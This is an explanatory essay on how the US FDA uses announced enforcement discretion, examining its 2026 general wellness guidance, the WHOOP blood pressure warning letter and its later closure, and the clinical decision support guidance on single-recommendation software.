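# Enforcement discretion as a way to govern fast-moving AI products

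## What it means for a regulator to announce that it will not enforce

Enforcement discretion is a regulator's power to choose which violations it will act against. Regulators use it daily because none has the staff to pursue every violation. Some go further and announce in advance that they do not intend to enforce certain requirements against a whole class of products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medicines, medical devices and most food, has governed much health software this way since the 1980s. In January 2026 it widened the practice for wearable sensors and for software that advises clinicians. It is an open question whether a similar approach, with conditions attached, could govern frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time).

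A wristband that estimates blood pressure shows what such an announcement does. The band shines light into the skin and detects the pulse from changes in the reflected light, and an app uses that signal to estimate systolic and diastolic pressure. What does US law require of the company that sells it, and what happens if the FDA says it will not enforce those requirements?

### What the law requires of the maker

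The answer depends on whether the band is a medical device. In US law, that is a product whose maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body, and it can be software alone. The maker's claims, labelling and design show the intended use. The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) gives the example of an app that switches on a small lamp. The app is not a device if the maker offers it for general lighting, but it is one if the maker promotes it to doctors as a light for examining patients.

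The test led to an open dispute over blood pressure bands. In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a maker of fitness bands, over a feature that gave daily blood pressure estimates. According to *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech*, by the law firm Blank Rome, the agency reasoned that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. It also cited WHOOP's use of the phrase "medical grade". WHOOP replied that the feature helped users understand how blood pressure relates to sleep, stress and exercise.

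If the band is a device, its maker faces premarket review, in which the FDA examines a product before the maker may sell it. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines the kind of review. A moderate-risk product usually goes through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. A device with no such predecessor can go through De Novo review, and high-risk devices generally need full premarket approval.

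Commentators disagree about how much protection this review gives. Watson, Chapman and colleagues (2023), who worked for a maker of digital treatments and for a drug company, present the system as rigorous in *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics*. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, describes 510(k) as a pathway designed to remove safety and efficacy testing, and reports that 96 percent of the more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices on the US market came through it.

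Other duties continue for the life of the product. The maker must register with the FDA, list the product, label it properly and follow good manufacturing practice. It must also file adverse event reports when the product may have caused harm or malfunctioned.

### What the announcement changes

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its policy on general wellness products, meaning low-risk products that their makers intend only to support general health or a healthy lifestyle. Its examples now include a wrist-worn product that reports blood pressure, provided the maker has validated the values and makes no medical claims. The agency's device centre writes in *General Wellness* (2026) that it "does not intend to examine" such products to determine whether they are devices or, if they are, whether they comply with device requirements. The requirements it lists cover every duty described above,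 including adverse event reporting.

The policy leaves the maker with almost no regulatory burden. The company can sell the band without a submission to the FDA. If the band shows a normal reading to someone with dangerously high blood pressure, the FDA does not intend to check whether the company reports the error. The agency also cautions that a product is not shown to be safe or effective just because the policy covers it.

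Announced non-enforcement is a public statement that a regulator does not intend to enforce stated requirements against a stated class of products. Because the statement is public, a company can judge for itself whether its product qualifies. But the company has only a statement of intention to rely on. The FDA explains in its 2022 software policy that enforcement discretion means it does not "at this time" intend to enforce requirements, and it notes in its wellness policy that the document does not "change or rescind any requirements" of the statute or regulations.

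The FDA makes these announcements in guidance, a kind of document that states an agency's current thinking and binds neither the agency nor the public. A company that relies on guidance acquires no rights from it. Suppose a later commissioner took a stricter view of wrist sensors and withdrew the wellness policy. A band that met the legal definition of a device would then be what it had been since its first day on sale, a device that had skipped review, and the FDA could demand that its maker comply. (How far the courts would restrain such a turn is a separate matter.)

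FDA guidance can last for decades or for weeks. The FDA's *Withdrawn or Expired Guidance* lists an enforcement policy for diagnostic X-ray systems that the agency issued in October 1993 and withdrew in March 2026. The guidance on clinical decision support, which the agency issued on the same day as the new wellness policy, lasted twenty-three days before the FDA (2026) replaced it.

### Other ways to leave the wristband alone

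Congress could remove the band from the FDA's authority altogether through a statutory exclusion, a law that puts a product outside the regulator's authority and so leaves no requirement to enforce. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 did this for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection with disease, but not for hardware. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that equivalent low-risk hardware depends on enforcement discretion, as does any product, software or not, whose maker says that healthy living may help with a chronic disease. The FDA may therefore have authority over a sleep sensor worn on the wrist but not over an app that charts sleep.

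Whether a product is excluded by statute or only benefits from enforcement discretion affects what the FDA can do later. Blank Rome asks which of these applies to the agency's blood pressure example, and observes that if the product is excluded, the FDA could not investigate whether its values are valid. The distinction also affects the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which polices hazards in ordinary goods. The FDA explains in a footnote that medical devices generally fall outside the commission's authority over consumer products. The commission could therefore have authority over an excluded band, but generally not over one that is legally a device, even while the FDA declines to examine it.

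The FDA could also lift a duty by formal exemption, which changes the rules themselves. If it issued an order exempting wrist-worn blood pressure estimators from premarket notification, a maker who skipped that step would break no rule. Other duties could still apply. The FDA gives the example of external penile rigidity devices, which need no premarket notification but remain subject to special controls against tissue injury and infection. Ending an exemption takes another formal act, such as the 2014 order that moved tanning lamps out of an exempt class. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* describes a similar distinction in Australia, where the regulator excludes some clinical software outright and exempts other software from registration but keeps it under a light-touch regime.

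A waiver is narrower, releasing one applicant from one requirement under a power the rules provide. The wristband's maker might ask the FDA to excuse it from a labelling rule that makes no sense for a product without a screen. Such individual decisions can be slow. Democracy Journal's *Fewer, Faster, Smarter* reports that by the time the Federal Aviation Administration granted Amazon an exemption to test its drones, Amazon had moved on to more advanced designs.

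A regulator uses a no-action letter to tell one company that it does not intend to act against a practice the company has described. The legal duty remains, as it does under announced non-enforcement, but a rival with an identical band could treat the letter only as a hint of how the regulator might respond to its own product. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme that relaxes some rules for selected companies for a limited time. The FDA might admit the band's maker to one and monitor the results while a few thousand people wear the band.

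The FDA could also do nothing and say nothing. This also leaves the duty in force, but the maker cannot tell whether the FDA is tolerating the product or has a backlog. The WHOOP dispute moved towards this after the FDA published its warning letter. According to Blank Rome, the letter stayed on the FDA's website for almost six months while WHOOP kept the blood pressure claims on its own site. A competitor deciding whether to build the same feature would have learned little from the dispute during that time.

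### Four questions to ask of any policy

Announced policies vary widely, but four features are enough to classify any of them: which products the policy covers, which duties it suspends, on what conditions, and for how long.

The wellness policy covers low-risk products with wellness uses only, and it leaves all the premarket and post-market requirements for devices unenforced. Its entry test can look like a condition. The wristband's maker must keep diagnosis out of its advertising and must have validated the band's values, but these requirements determine only whether the policy covers the band. Once the band is covered, the maker does not have to send the FDA data, report complaints or apply for renewal. Under conditional non-enforcement, by contrast, the leniency lasts only while the company meets stated duties such as reporting data. A recommendation is weaker than an entry test or a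 condition. In its 2022 software policy, the FDA "strongly recommends" that makers of software that may be a device follow its quality rules, but it does not make the leniency depend on their doing so.

The FDA's wellness policy has no end date. The previous version remained in place from September 2019 until the agency revised it.

### The case for informality, and how it hardens

*Agency Threats* (Wu, 2011) defends regulators' use of revocable statements instead of rules. The paper is about threats, the warnings that agencies issue in place of rules or formal cases, which most legal scholars treated as a symptom of a broken rulemaking process. Wu argues that the right tool depends on the state of the industry. When a technology or business model is new and the facts are unclear and still changing, a rule may lock in a mistake, whereas an agency can easily revise a warning. He concedes that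 informality is much harder to justify in a mature, settled industry.

An agency that names the products it will leave alone also signals which ones it may pursue, so a promise of leniency is also an implicit threat. The FDA sent two such signals with its letter to WHOOP and its wellness policy of the following January, and it shifted its position on blood pressure from the first to the second without writing a rule. A supporter of Wu would say the system worked. Brito (2014), a critic, notes that agencies often use informal pronouncements to avoid executive review and other checks, and he objects to making policy through threats that an agency could never enforce. His objection to unenforceable threats hardly applies to the FDA's leniency, because a statute backs it, but his concern about accountability does, because a few pages of guidance can release a whole class of products from review.

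Cortez (2014), in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, made a different objection, about time. His case study was the FDA's first attempt at a software policy.

By the mid-1980s software was common in medical practice, and regulators were unsure how the 1976 law on devices applied to it. Vincent Brannigan, a professor at the University of Maryland, told a congressional hearing in 1986 that FDA staff seemed to think of it as "some kind of new bedpan". In September 1987, as Kim recounts, the agency published a draft policy that for the first time claimed some stand-alone medical software as devices. The same draft excused a good deal of it. Watson and colleagues list the software whose makers did not have to register, list their products or notify the FDA before sale:

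- general-purpose products
- programs that licensed practitioners made for use in their own practice
- programs for teaching and non-clinical research
- programs that left an opportunity for "competent human intervention"

The last category was potentially the widest. *Genetic database software as medical devices* quotes the FDA's explanation of the idea, which is that a clinician can use judgement and experience to check and interpret the output before it affects anyone's health. A program that left no room for such a check did need premarket notification.

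The FDA restated the policy in 1989, still as a draft, and worked from it for well over a decade. Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA to hold medical software hearing* (1996) reported that the agency had scheduled a two-day workshop to clear up confusion about its requirements. In January 2005 the FDA withdrew the draft because it had decided that the draft did not adequately address software, which had multiplied and grown more complex. *New FDA Draft Guidance Sheds Light On Regulation of 'Mobile Medical Apps'*, an article by regulatory lawyers in BNA Medical Devices Law & Industry Report, says industry was left "somewhat in the dark". The FDA did not finalize its policy on mobile medical apps until September 2013.

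Cortez argues from this history that when a regulator starts out flexible, it sets a weak default that persists through inertia until an outside shock, usually a tragedy, revives interest in regulation. Kim's account is bleaker, since even deaths did not lead to an adequate response. Software faults in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, killed patients in the 1980s, and Kim argues that the decades of nonbinding guidance that followed did little to address the complexity of software. Cortez contrasts the FDA with the Federal Communications Commission, which also began by using threats to regulate the internet but soon turned them into binding regulations and enforced them.

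The draft policy is good evidence that a stopgap can outlive its purpose. It is weaker evidence that patients fared worse, since nobody can say which programs a stricter FDA would have stopped, or how many of those were useful. Watson and colleagues observe that many of the software types Congress excluded from the device definition in 2016 matched the FDA's existing risk-based approach. This could mean that the agency had judged well, or only that Congress wrote the agency's leniency into law.

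Wu and Cortez both accept informal tools within limits. Wu confines them to unsettled industries, and Cortez accepts them as a short-term step towards binding rules. They still disagree over whether an agency will notice when the unsettled period has ended, which is unusually hard to do with software. The FDA withdrew its 1989 draft because the technology kept changing, and it has kept changing since, so the uncertainty that justifies informality on Wu's account may never end. Cortez suggests timing rules as one remedy. Such a rule could set an expiry date, which would force the agency to review its approach even if the industry had never settled down.

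## General wellness products and the meaning of low risk

The FDA's general wellness guidance has gone through four versions since January 2015, with the same basic test in each. The policy covers a product if its maker intends it only for wellness use and it presents a low risk to users and other people. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that the changes of 6 January 2026 focus on sensors. The changes also reversed the position on blood pressure that the FDA had taken against WHOOP six months earlier.

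### The two-part test

Under its general wellness policy, the FDA accepts two kinds of claim. The first kind mentions no disease and concerns weight, fitness, relaxation, mental acuity, self-esteem, sleep or sexual function. For example, a company can claim that its product tracks sleep trends or improves the flow of "qi". The second kind mentions a chronic disease, but only to claim that healthy choices "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it. The FDA expects peer-reviewed publications or statements from professional bodies to support the link. A company can link its activity tracker to a lower risk of high blood pressure if it uses that wording, but the policy no longer applies if it advertises the tracker as a treatment for obesity.

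The FDA then considers risk. Its policy excludes any product that is invasive (meaning that it pierces the skin or a mucous membrane), is implanted, or uses a technology, such as a laser or radiation, that could endanger someone unless specific regulatory controls apply. For example, the policy excludes lasers for rejuvenating the skin because they can cause burns, even though looking younger is a wellness aim. The FDA also advises makers to consider whether it already regulates products of the same type, and it later used this advice against WHOOP.

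All three questions concern what a product does to the body, not what happens when its reading is wrong. In its example of an app that logs workouts, the FDA concedes that monitoring carries risks "such as inaccuracy", but concludes that without disease claims the technology needs no specific controls. For a product that only reports information, then, the risk test largely depends on the claims test. A wrong heart rate reading counts as low risk because the maker has not offered it for medical use, regardless of how the wearer uses it.

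Once a product qualifies as a low-risk general wellness product, the FDA does not check whether it meets any of the requirements for devices, including adverse event reporting. FDA staff have confirmed that this also applies to the cybersecurity requirements. Adverse event reporting differs from the other requirements because the FDA could learn from the reports that a product it had assumed to be low risk was hurting people.

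### What Congress excluded and what the FDA overlooks

The guidance covers some products that Congress has excluded from the definition of a medical device and others that depend on enforcement discretion. The FDA labels three of its nine examples "not a device function": an app that plays relaxing music, a workout log and a food diary. An app that reminds people to avoid strong sun is also software, but it depends on enforcement discretion because its maker mentions skin cancer. A pulse monitor for hikers also depends on discretion, because the exclusion covers only software.

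If the FDA withdrew the guidance, the food diary would still need no review, but the makers of the sun app and the pulse monitor could face the full set of device requirements.

The FDA does not intend to examine whether products under the policy are devices, so a company with a borderline product may never find out whether its product is one. The uncertainty is greater for AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2026 guidance does not specifically address AI-enabled products, such as AI that analyzes data from a wearable.

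### What a sensor may report

The 2026 guidance covers sensors that estimate measurements such as blood pressure, oxygen saturation, blood glucose or heart rate variability (the variation in time between heartbeats). Summaries by the Congressional Research Service and in King & Spalding's *FDA Updates General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Guidance Documents* (2026) group the conditions slightly differently, but there are six:

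- The product does not pierce the skin and is not an implant.
- It uses no technology that could endanger people without specific controls.
- Its maker does not intend it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease.
- Its maker does not intend it to replace a device that the FDA has authorised.
- It does not prompt or guide specific clinical action.
- It shows no values that mimic those used clinically, unless the maker has validated them.

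At an FDA town hall for industry on 11 February 2026, staff explained how they interpret these conditions (FDA, 2026). They said that products with these sensors are not among the wellness products whose makers may mention a disease, so the maker of a blood pressure band cannot use the "may help to reduce the risk" wording open to the maker of a diet app. An inflatable cuff may qualify in some contexts, but a blood oxygen monitor for infants may not, because measuring an infant's oxygen may have nothing to do with a healthy lifestyle.

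The validation condition matters most for blood pressure, where the band's numbers look like a doctor's. FDA staff told the town hall that there are "no specific requirements for validation". A manufacturer's own testing can suffice. The FDA encourages companies to consult existing standards and publish their results, and it may ask for a summary from a company that does not publish. The agency does not check the data before the product goes on sale. Because the policy sets no maximum error and no minimum number of test subjects, two bands of very different accuracy could both qualify. Blank Rome calls validation a "confusing caveat". It also makes marketing awkward, because a company must show that its values reflect clinical ones but may not claim clinical accuracy.

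A product may also notify users that seeing a health professional could help when a reading falls outside the range suited to wellness use. The FDA sets four limits on such notifications:

- They do not name a disease or medical condition.
- They do not describe the reading as abnormal, pathological or diagnostic.
- They include no clinical thresholds, diagnoses or treatment recommendations.
- They do not provide continuing alerts or monitoring to manage a disease.

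Staff used resting heart rate as an example. Doctors accept 100 beats per minute as a threshold for tachycardia, an abnormally fast heartbeat. A watch may notify its wearer at that point and call the rate "high", but the message must not include the figure or name the condition. It may include a number if the user chose the threshold or if the threshold reflects the user's typical values. The message must not use colours or sounds that mark the reading as abnormal.

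### Three products under the test

The FDA's new example of a general wellness product is a wristband that uses motion and optical sensors to report hours slept, sleep quality, pulse rate and estimated blood pressure. It does not pierce the skin, and its technology needs no special controls. It qualifies as long as its maker has validated the measurements and does not imply a medical use.

A glucose sensor with microneedles does not count as low risk under the FDA's policy, because the needles penetrate the outermost layer of the skin. That makes the product invasive, however careful its maker's claims are. In the FDA's example, the sensor shows people how their bodies respond to certain foods, and its maker expressly warns people with diabetes or prediabetes not to use it. The FDA accepts this as a wellness use, provided the maker has validated the values. King & Spalding note that the previous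 guidance had left the status of glucose monitors unclear. A sensor that estimated glucose without piercing the skin could qualify as a general wellness product, and the policy does not require it to be as accurate as a microneedle sensor. An app could also qualify if it gave wellness advice based on readings from a separate glucose monitor that is itself a medical device.

Suppose the wristband's maker keeps the same hardware and software but starts advertising the band as "medical grade". The band no longer qualifies as a general wellness product, because the FDA does not accept claims of medical grade, clinical accuracy or clinical equivalence in such a product's labelling or advertising. The agency could then enforce every device requirement it had chosen not to enforce, from premarket review to adverse event reporting. The band's readings are as accurate as before, but the rule still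 makes some sense because a wearer who believes the band is medical grade is more likely to trust a wrong reading.

### How the policy loosened

In its January 2015 draft, the FDA limited the policy to products with a "very low risk" and excluded any that raised novel questions of usability or questions of biocompatibility (whether a material harms the tissue it touches). The FDA dropped both exclusions and the word "very" from the final version of July 2016. It also relaxed its limits on some claims. The draft ruled out any claim to help treat anxiety, but the final version ruled out only claims about treating an anxiety disorder and accepted software that "may help living well with anxiety".

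Congress passed its exclusion for wellness software that December. In September 2019 the FDA revised the guidance to show which of its examples were no longer devices. Every version, including the draft, listed a pulse monitor for exercise and hiking as an acceptable product. But Covington points out that the version before 2026 left open which other bodily measurements could count as wellness.

### The WHOOP case

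WHOOP released its Blood Pressure Insights feature in 2025, while that question was still open. According to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, the user calibrates the feature once with an ordinary blood pressure cuff. The band then records heart rate, heart rate variability and patterns of blood flow during sleep, and the app shows estimates of systolic and diastolic pressure each morning. WHOOP said it had trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and validated the results against clinical readings.

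WHOOP met FDA staff twice in May. In a letter on 2 June, it argued that the feature was not a device because the company did not intend it for diagnosis or treatment, and that the statutory exclusion for wellness software applied in any case. The FDA sent its warning letter on 14 July, even though the politics seemed to favour the company. At the end of June Robert F. Kennedy, the health secretary, whose department includes the FDA, had told a House committee that he would like all Americans to use wearables (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, *Blood Pressure Rising*, 2025).

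In that letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), the FDA argued mainly from intended use. It held that blood pressure estimates are "inherently associated" with diagnosis, so a product designed to provide them is a device whatever its maker calls it. The agency had already cleared blood pressure monitors whose labels did not mention diagnosis either. It also objected to WHOOP's statement that "higher blood pressure may be an indicator of poor sleep", and to a gauge that marked a target range in green, yellow and orange. The FDA considered WHOOP's disclaimers insufficient and cited evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. It rejected the statutory exclusion on similar grounds, reasoning that a measurement so closely tied to a disease could not be "unrelated" to it.

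The FDA added that the feature would fall outside the wellness policy even if its purpose were wellness. "Providing blood pressure estimation is not a low-risk function," it wrote. Falsely low readings might reassure someone with hypertension. A doctor who then measured a high value might mistake it for white coat hypertension, a rise in blood pressure caused by the visit itself. Treatment could come late or never, and the FDA listed stroke, heart failure and premature death among the possible results. The FDA was judging risk by the consequences of wrong information, which the three risk questions don't cover. To connect this reasoning to the guidance, the FDA relied on the guidance's advice about products of the same type, since the agency already regulated blood pressure monitors.

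The agency gave WHOOP fifteen working days to respond and warned of seizure, an injunction or fines. WHOOP refused to disable the feature, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). It defended itself publicly by comparing blood pressure to respiratory rate and other measurements that wearables commonly report without clearance.

Karow (2026), in *WHOOP, There It Is*, criticises both the FDA and WHOOP. Karow, a consultant to device companies, argues that on the FDA's reasoning a bathroom scale would be a medical device, because weight is associated with obesity. She also observes that many fitness products use traffic-light colours. But WHOOP's users had to calibrate the feature with a medical device, and the company sold it in its most expensive subscription tier alongside features that the FDA had cleared. Aktiia and Apple obtained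 clearance for their own blood pressure and hypertension products. The comparison with scales is a good reply to the FDA's argument about intended use but a weaker one to its argument about risk, because hypertension often has no symptoms and a false reading may be the only information the wearer has.

The FDA published the new guidance, with its wrist-worn example, in January 2026. It released no draft and held no comment period beforehand, according to King & Spalding. Later that month, Karow found that WHOOP had removed the words "medical" and "clinical grade" from its description of the feature but seemed to have changed little else. A spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the company eventually adjusted the boundaries on its dial so users would not mistake them for clinical categories. The company called its changes "purely visual" in Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement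 against Whoop*.

The FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026 with a short letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026). The agency cited WHOOP's changes and the updated guidance, and wrote that it "does not intend to enforce" the device requirements for the feature "as modified". It added that the decision did not cover other products or further modifications.

The two main arguments in the FDA's 2025 letter no longer fit its policy, which now accepts that a blood pressure estimate can have a wellness purpose and a low risk. The closing letter shows that the FDA would not send such a letter over the modified feature today. It could still object to "medical-grade" in WHOOP's original marketing, and perhaps to the coloured gauge, although Karow notes that the guidance does not settle whether an interface may use colour coding. Blank Rome considers the agency unlikely to act again over a measurement solely because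 of what it may indicate.

The closing letter does not address the danger of falsely low readings that the FDA described in 2025. The validation condition partly addresses that danger, but it relies on testing that the FDA does not review before sale. The agency also did not concede WHOOP's claim that a statutory exclusion keeps the feature from being a device. It granted only enforcement discretion, so a later FDA could return to the "inherent association" argument without contradicting the letter.

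## Clinical decision support and the single recommendation

The FDA revised its policy on clinical decision support on the same day it admitted blood pressure estimates to the wellness category. Clinical decision support is software that gives a health professional information or recommendations about a patient's care. It might warn a doctor that two drugs interact or rank the treatments for a patient's arthritis. Congress excluded some of this software from device law in 2016, and the FDA has since published five versions of its guidance on where the exclusion ends. Much of the dispute over that boundary has been about software that gives the doctor a single recommendation instead of a list.

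### The four criteria

The 21st Century Cures Act excludes a decision support function only if it meets four criteria. The FDA illustrates each one in its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

The first criterion excludes software intended to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system. Software can meet this criterion if it works from a radiologist's written report instead of the scan itself. The frequency of measurement also matters, because the FDA treats one blood glucose result from a laboratory as medical information but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern.

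The second criterion lets the software instead use medical information about the patient or general medical information such as clinical guidelines. Software passes if it flags a low potassium result when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin. It fails if it bases a diagnosis on information that nobody can trace to "well-understood and accepted sources", such as peer-reviewed studies.

Under the third criterion, the software must support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. Software that ranks treatments for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, meets this criterion, but an insulin calculator for people with diabetes does not, because patients use it. The statute does not specify whether software that tells a doctor to do one particular thing qualifies. FDLI's *21st Century Cures Act Provides (Some) Clarity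 on FDA's Regulation of Software* warned early on that it was unclear how the FDA would distinguish supporting a professional from directing a result.

The fourth criterion requires that the professional be able to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the maker does not intend anyone to rely primarily on them. This resembles the "competent human intervention" of the FDA's 1987 draft. In one FDA example that meets the criterion, software lists treatments for kidney failure, names the guideline it follows, shows how the patient's details match it, and points out any missing data. In an example that fails, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but does not adequately disclose which inputs it uses, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced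 its suggestions.

Software that meets all four criteria is not a device, but Congress let the health secretary bring a function back under device law on finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary must do this by a final order, after notice and a comment period. Congress also required a public report every two years on the risks and benefits of the excluded software. The fourth report, the FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024), found more benefits than risks.

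### How the FDA's reading narrowed

In its first draft, *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software* (2017), the FDA relied mainly on the fourth criterion. It wrote that the user "should be able to reach the same recommendation on his or her own" from publicly available sources. The software could offer one suggestion or several. The FDA excluded software from the definition of a device if it suggested platinum-based chemotherapy for patients with a BRCA mutation, or if it told a doctor whether test results met the definition of diabetes. But software that used an undisclosed algorithm to choose a class of blood pressure drug remained a device.

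The 2017 draft proposed enforcement discretion for some software that advises patients. For software for clinicians that fell outside the exclusion, it only continued an existing lenient policy on routine medical calculators.

The FDA went further in a second draft, which it announced in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2019). It adopted a risk scale from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Overhauls its Draft Guidance on Clinical Decision Support CDS Software* (2019), the scale considers whether the patient's condition is critical, serious or non-serious, and whether the software's output treats or diagnoses the condition, drives its management, or only informs that management. The nine combinations fall into four categories, from low to very high impact.

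The FDA proposed not to enforce device requirements against software that only informed the management of a non-serious condition. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* (2022) gives the example of software that uses health records, environmental conditions and patients' reports to suggest possible allergens to a doctor. Three of the nine combinations of software function and condition severity have the lowest risk rating, but the proposal covered only one of them. It excluded software that informs the management of a serious condition, even though that software has the same rating. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who represents software companies, complained that the FDA still wanted to review some software for non-serious conditions, according to MobiHealthNews' *FDA releases revised draft guidance CDS software final guidelines device*.

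The FDA issued the proposal only as a draft, and it never took effect. The final version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (September 2022), omitted the risk scale and the promise of leniency, and it narrowed the exclusion. Software now failed the third criterion if it supported a time-critical decision or provided "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". The FDA counted a risk score as a specific output, and even a notice that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease. The chemotherapy software that the 2017 draft had placed outside device law now appeared to be a device, although Congress had not changed the statute.

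Akin Gump was surprised that the FDA had not published such large changes for comment first. MedTech Dive reported that others found the added clarity helpful, including the Mayo Clinic and Bayesian Health, which makes software for detecting sepsis.

### The petition and the plural

In February 2023 the Clinical Decision Support Coalition formally asked the FDA to rescind the guidance, in a citizen petition written by Thompson. The coalition's members included software developers, clinical societies, patient groups and insurers. They wanted the FDA to accept software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, and to stop automatically treating software for urgent decisions as a device. RAPS's *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance* quotes the coalition's charge that the agency was attempting an "end run around" the Cures Act. In 2024 Bill Cassidy, who later chaired the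 Senate health committee, also argued that the guidance departed from the Act.

The FDA denied the petition on 17 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. According to Ropes & Gray's *The Biden Administration's Swan Song on Digital Health* (2025), the agency defended its reading of the third criterion by noting that Congress had written "recommendations" in the plural. It also said that innovation has no value without assurance that the products are safe and effective. The same day, it rejected a second petition, from the law professor Barbara Evans, who had argued that the guidance restricted physicians' speech. The FDA denied that the First Amendment protects the software's output and argued that the guidance would survive review even if it did.

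The FDA's argument from the plural word "recommendations" is weak. A program that gives one suggestion for each of a thousand patients still provides recommendations, and the FDA had accepted single suggestions in 2017 under the same wording. Its better argument was that doctors are more likely to defer to a single answer.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA's guidance of 6 January 2026 did not adopt the coalition's reading. The agency still holds that software fails the third criterion, and is therefore a device, if it provides a specific output or directive. But it added that it does not intend to enforce device requirements when "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets all the other criteria. This policy has no end date and does not require makers to report data.

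Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes software with a single recommendation as potentially "non-device", which would mean that Congress had excluded it. FDA staff described it differently at a March webinar. The slides, Faruq and Deoras's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), state that each example of the new policy meets every criterion "except for Criterion 3".

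Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, observe that the result is the same for developers, but that the FDA can still withdraw its discretion. The agency could do so just by revising its guidance, without the formal order and finding of likely harm that the statute requires for excluded software. The discretion also leaves a gap in oversight, because the FDA does not enforce adverse event reporting for this software, and the reports Congress requires every two years cover only the functions Congress excluded.

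Gonzalez and Newberger find it unclear why the FDA did not broaden its reading of the third criterion, possibly because it had defended that reading only a year earlier when it denied the petition. Enforcement discretion let the agency give the coalition much of what it wanted without conceding the legal argument.

The FDA did not give the coalition what it wanted on urgent decisions. It removed urgency from its explanation of the third criterion but kept it under the fourth, reasoning that a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for an urgent recommendation. Software must meet the fourth criterion to benefit from the new policy, so urgent uses remain under active regulation. Hospital sepsis alerts, for example, are still devices. Removing urgency from the explanation of the third criterion does address a criticism reported in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised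 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), that nothing in that criterion mentions time.

In the 29 January reissue, the FDA only tidied up this change by deleting leftover references to time-critical decisions on two pages. It described this in the revision history as a "minor correction".

### What counts as clinically appropriate

The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". Covington points out that the agency also does not tell developers how to judge when only one recommendation qualifies. The agency's closest guidance is an example of software that suggests diagnoses, which may present just one when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

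Its other examples fit the phrase less closely. One program assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single course of care, such as conservative management or referral to a spine surgeon. Each course is appropriate for some patients, so the FDA must mean that only one is appropriate for the patient in question. Another program recommends a specific antibiotic, although doctors can often choose among several. A risk score does not fit the phrase because it gives a probability rather than an option. The staff slides refer to "one clinically appropriate output", which fits a score better but excludes much less.

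The company first decides whether only one recommendation is appropriate, and the FDA does not check that decision before sale. A cautious company might limit its software to cases where a guideline names one treatment, while a bolder one could argue that its algorithm identifies the best treatment for each patient, so only one is ever appropriate. The FDA's wording does not clearly rule out that argument.

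### The cardiovascular example

The FDA's first example under the new policy is software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks. It uses the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and level of BNP, a hormone that the heart releases under strain. These are ordinary measurements and test results, so the software meets the first two criteria. It fails the third because a risk score is a specific output. If the doctor has the time and information to review the basis for the score, the software meets the fourth, and the FDA does not enforce its device requirements. Under the 2022 guidance, the same software was a device, and the FDA did not offer this discretion.

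Now suppose the maker keeps the same inputs but has the software predict the risk of an event in the next 24 hours. Faruq and Deoras list this version as failing the fourth criterion. A doctor who learns that a patient may have a heart attack by tomorrow has to act quickly, and the FDA does not expect the doctor to review the basis for the prediction first. The maker would need to meet all the device requirements.

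In another version, the maker keeps the longer forecast but adds genetic variants with no established relevance to the prediction. This version fails the first criterion because the FDA treats genetic sequence data as a pattern, and the second because data without established relevance does not count as medical information. The FDA does accept some software that uses genetic results, such as software that uses the BRCA1 status in a patient's medical record to recommend that a doctor consider more frequent mammograms.

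The same approach runs through the other examples. In each case a small change in the inputs or the timing removes the leniency, as the staff slides show:

| Software the FDA leaves alone | Version it still regulates | Criterion the second version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment from the diagnosis, age and other conditions | Also analyzes PET brain scans | First |
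| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, hospital stays and past antibiotic use | Also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose infections | First |
| Drafts a report and diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Analyzes the image to produce the findings | First |
| Chooses a course of care for chronic low back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury | Fourth |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements | Fourth |

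Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA does not say where it draws the line between a 24-hour forecast and a longer one. The transplant example suggests that 90 days can be long enough, but a company that predicts risk over a week or a month has little guidance. The length of the forecast is also only a rough guide to how long the doctor has to decide, which is what matters under the fourth criterion. For example, the FDA regulates software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings, and calls its use time-critical without specifying any period.

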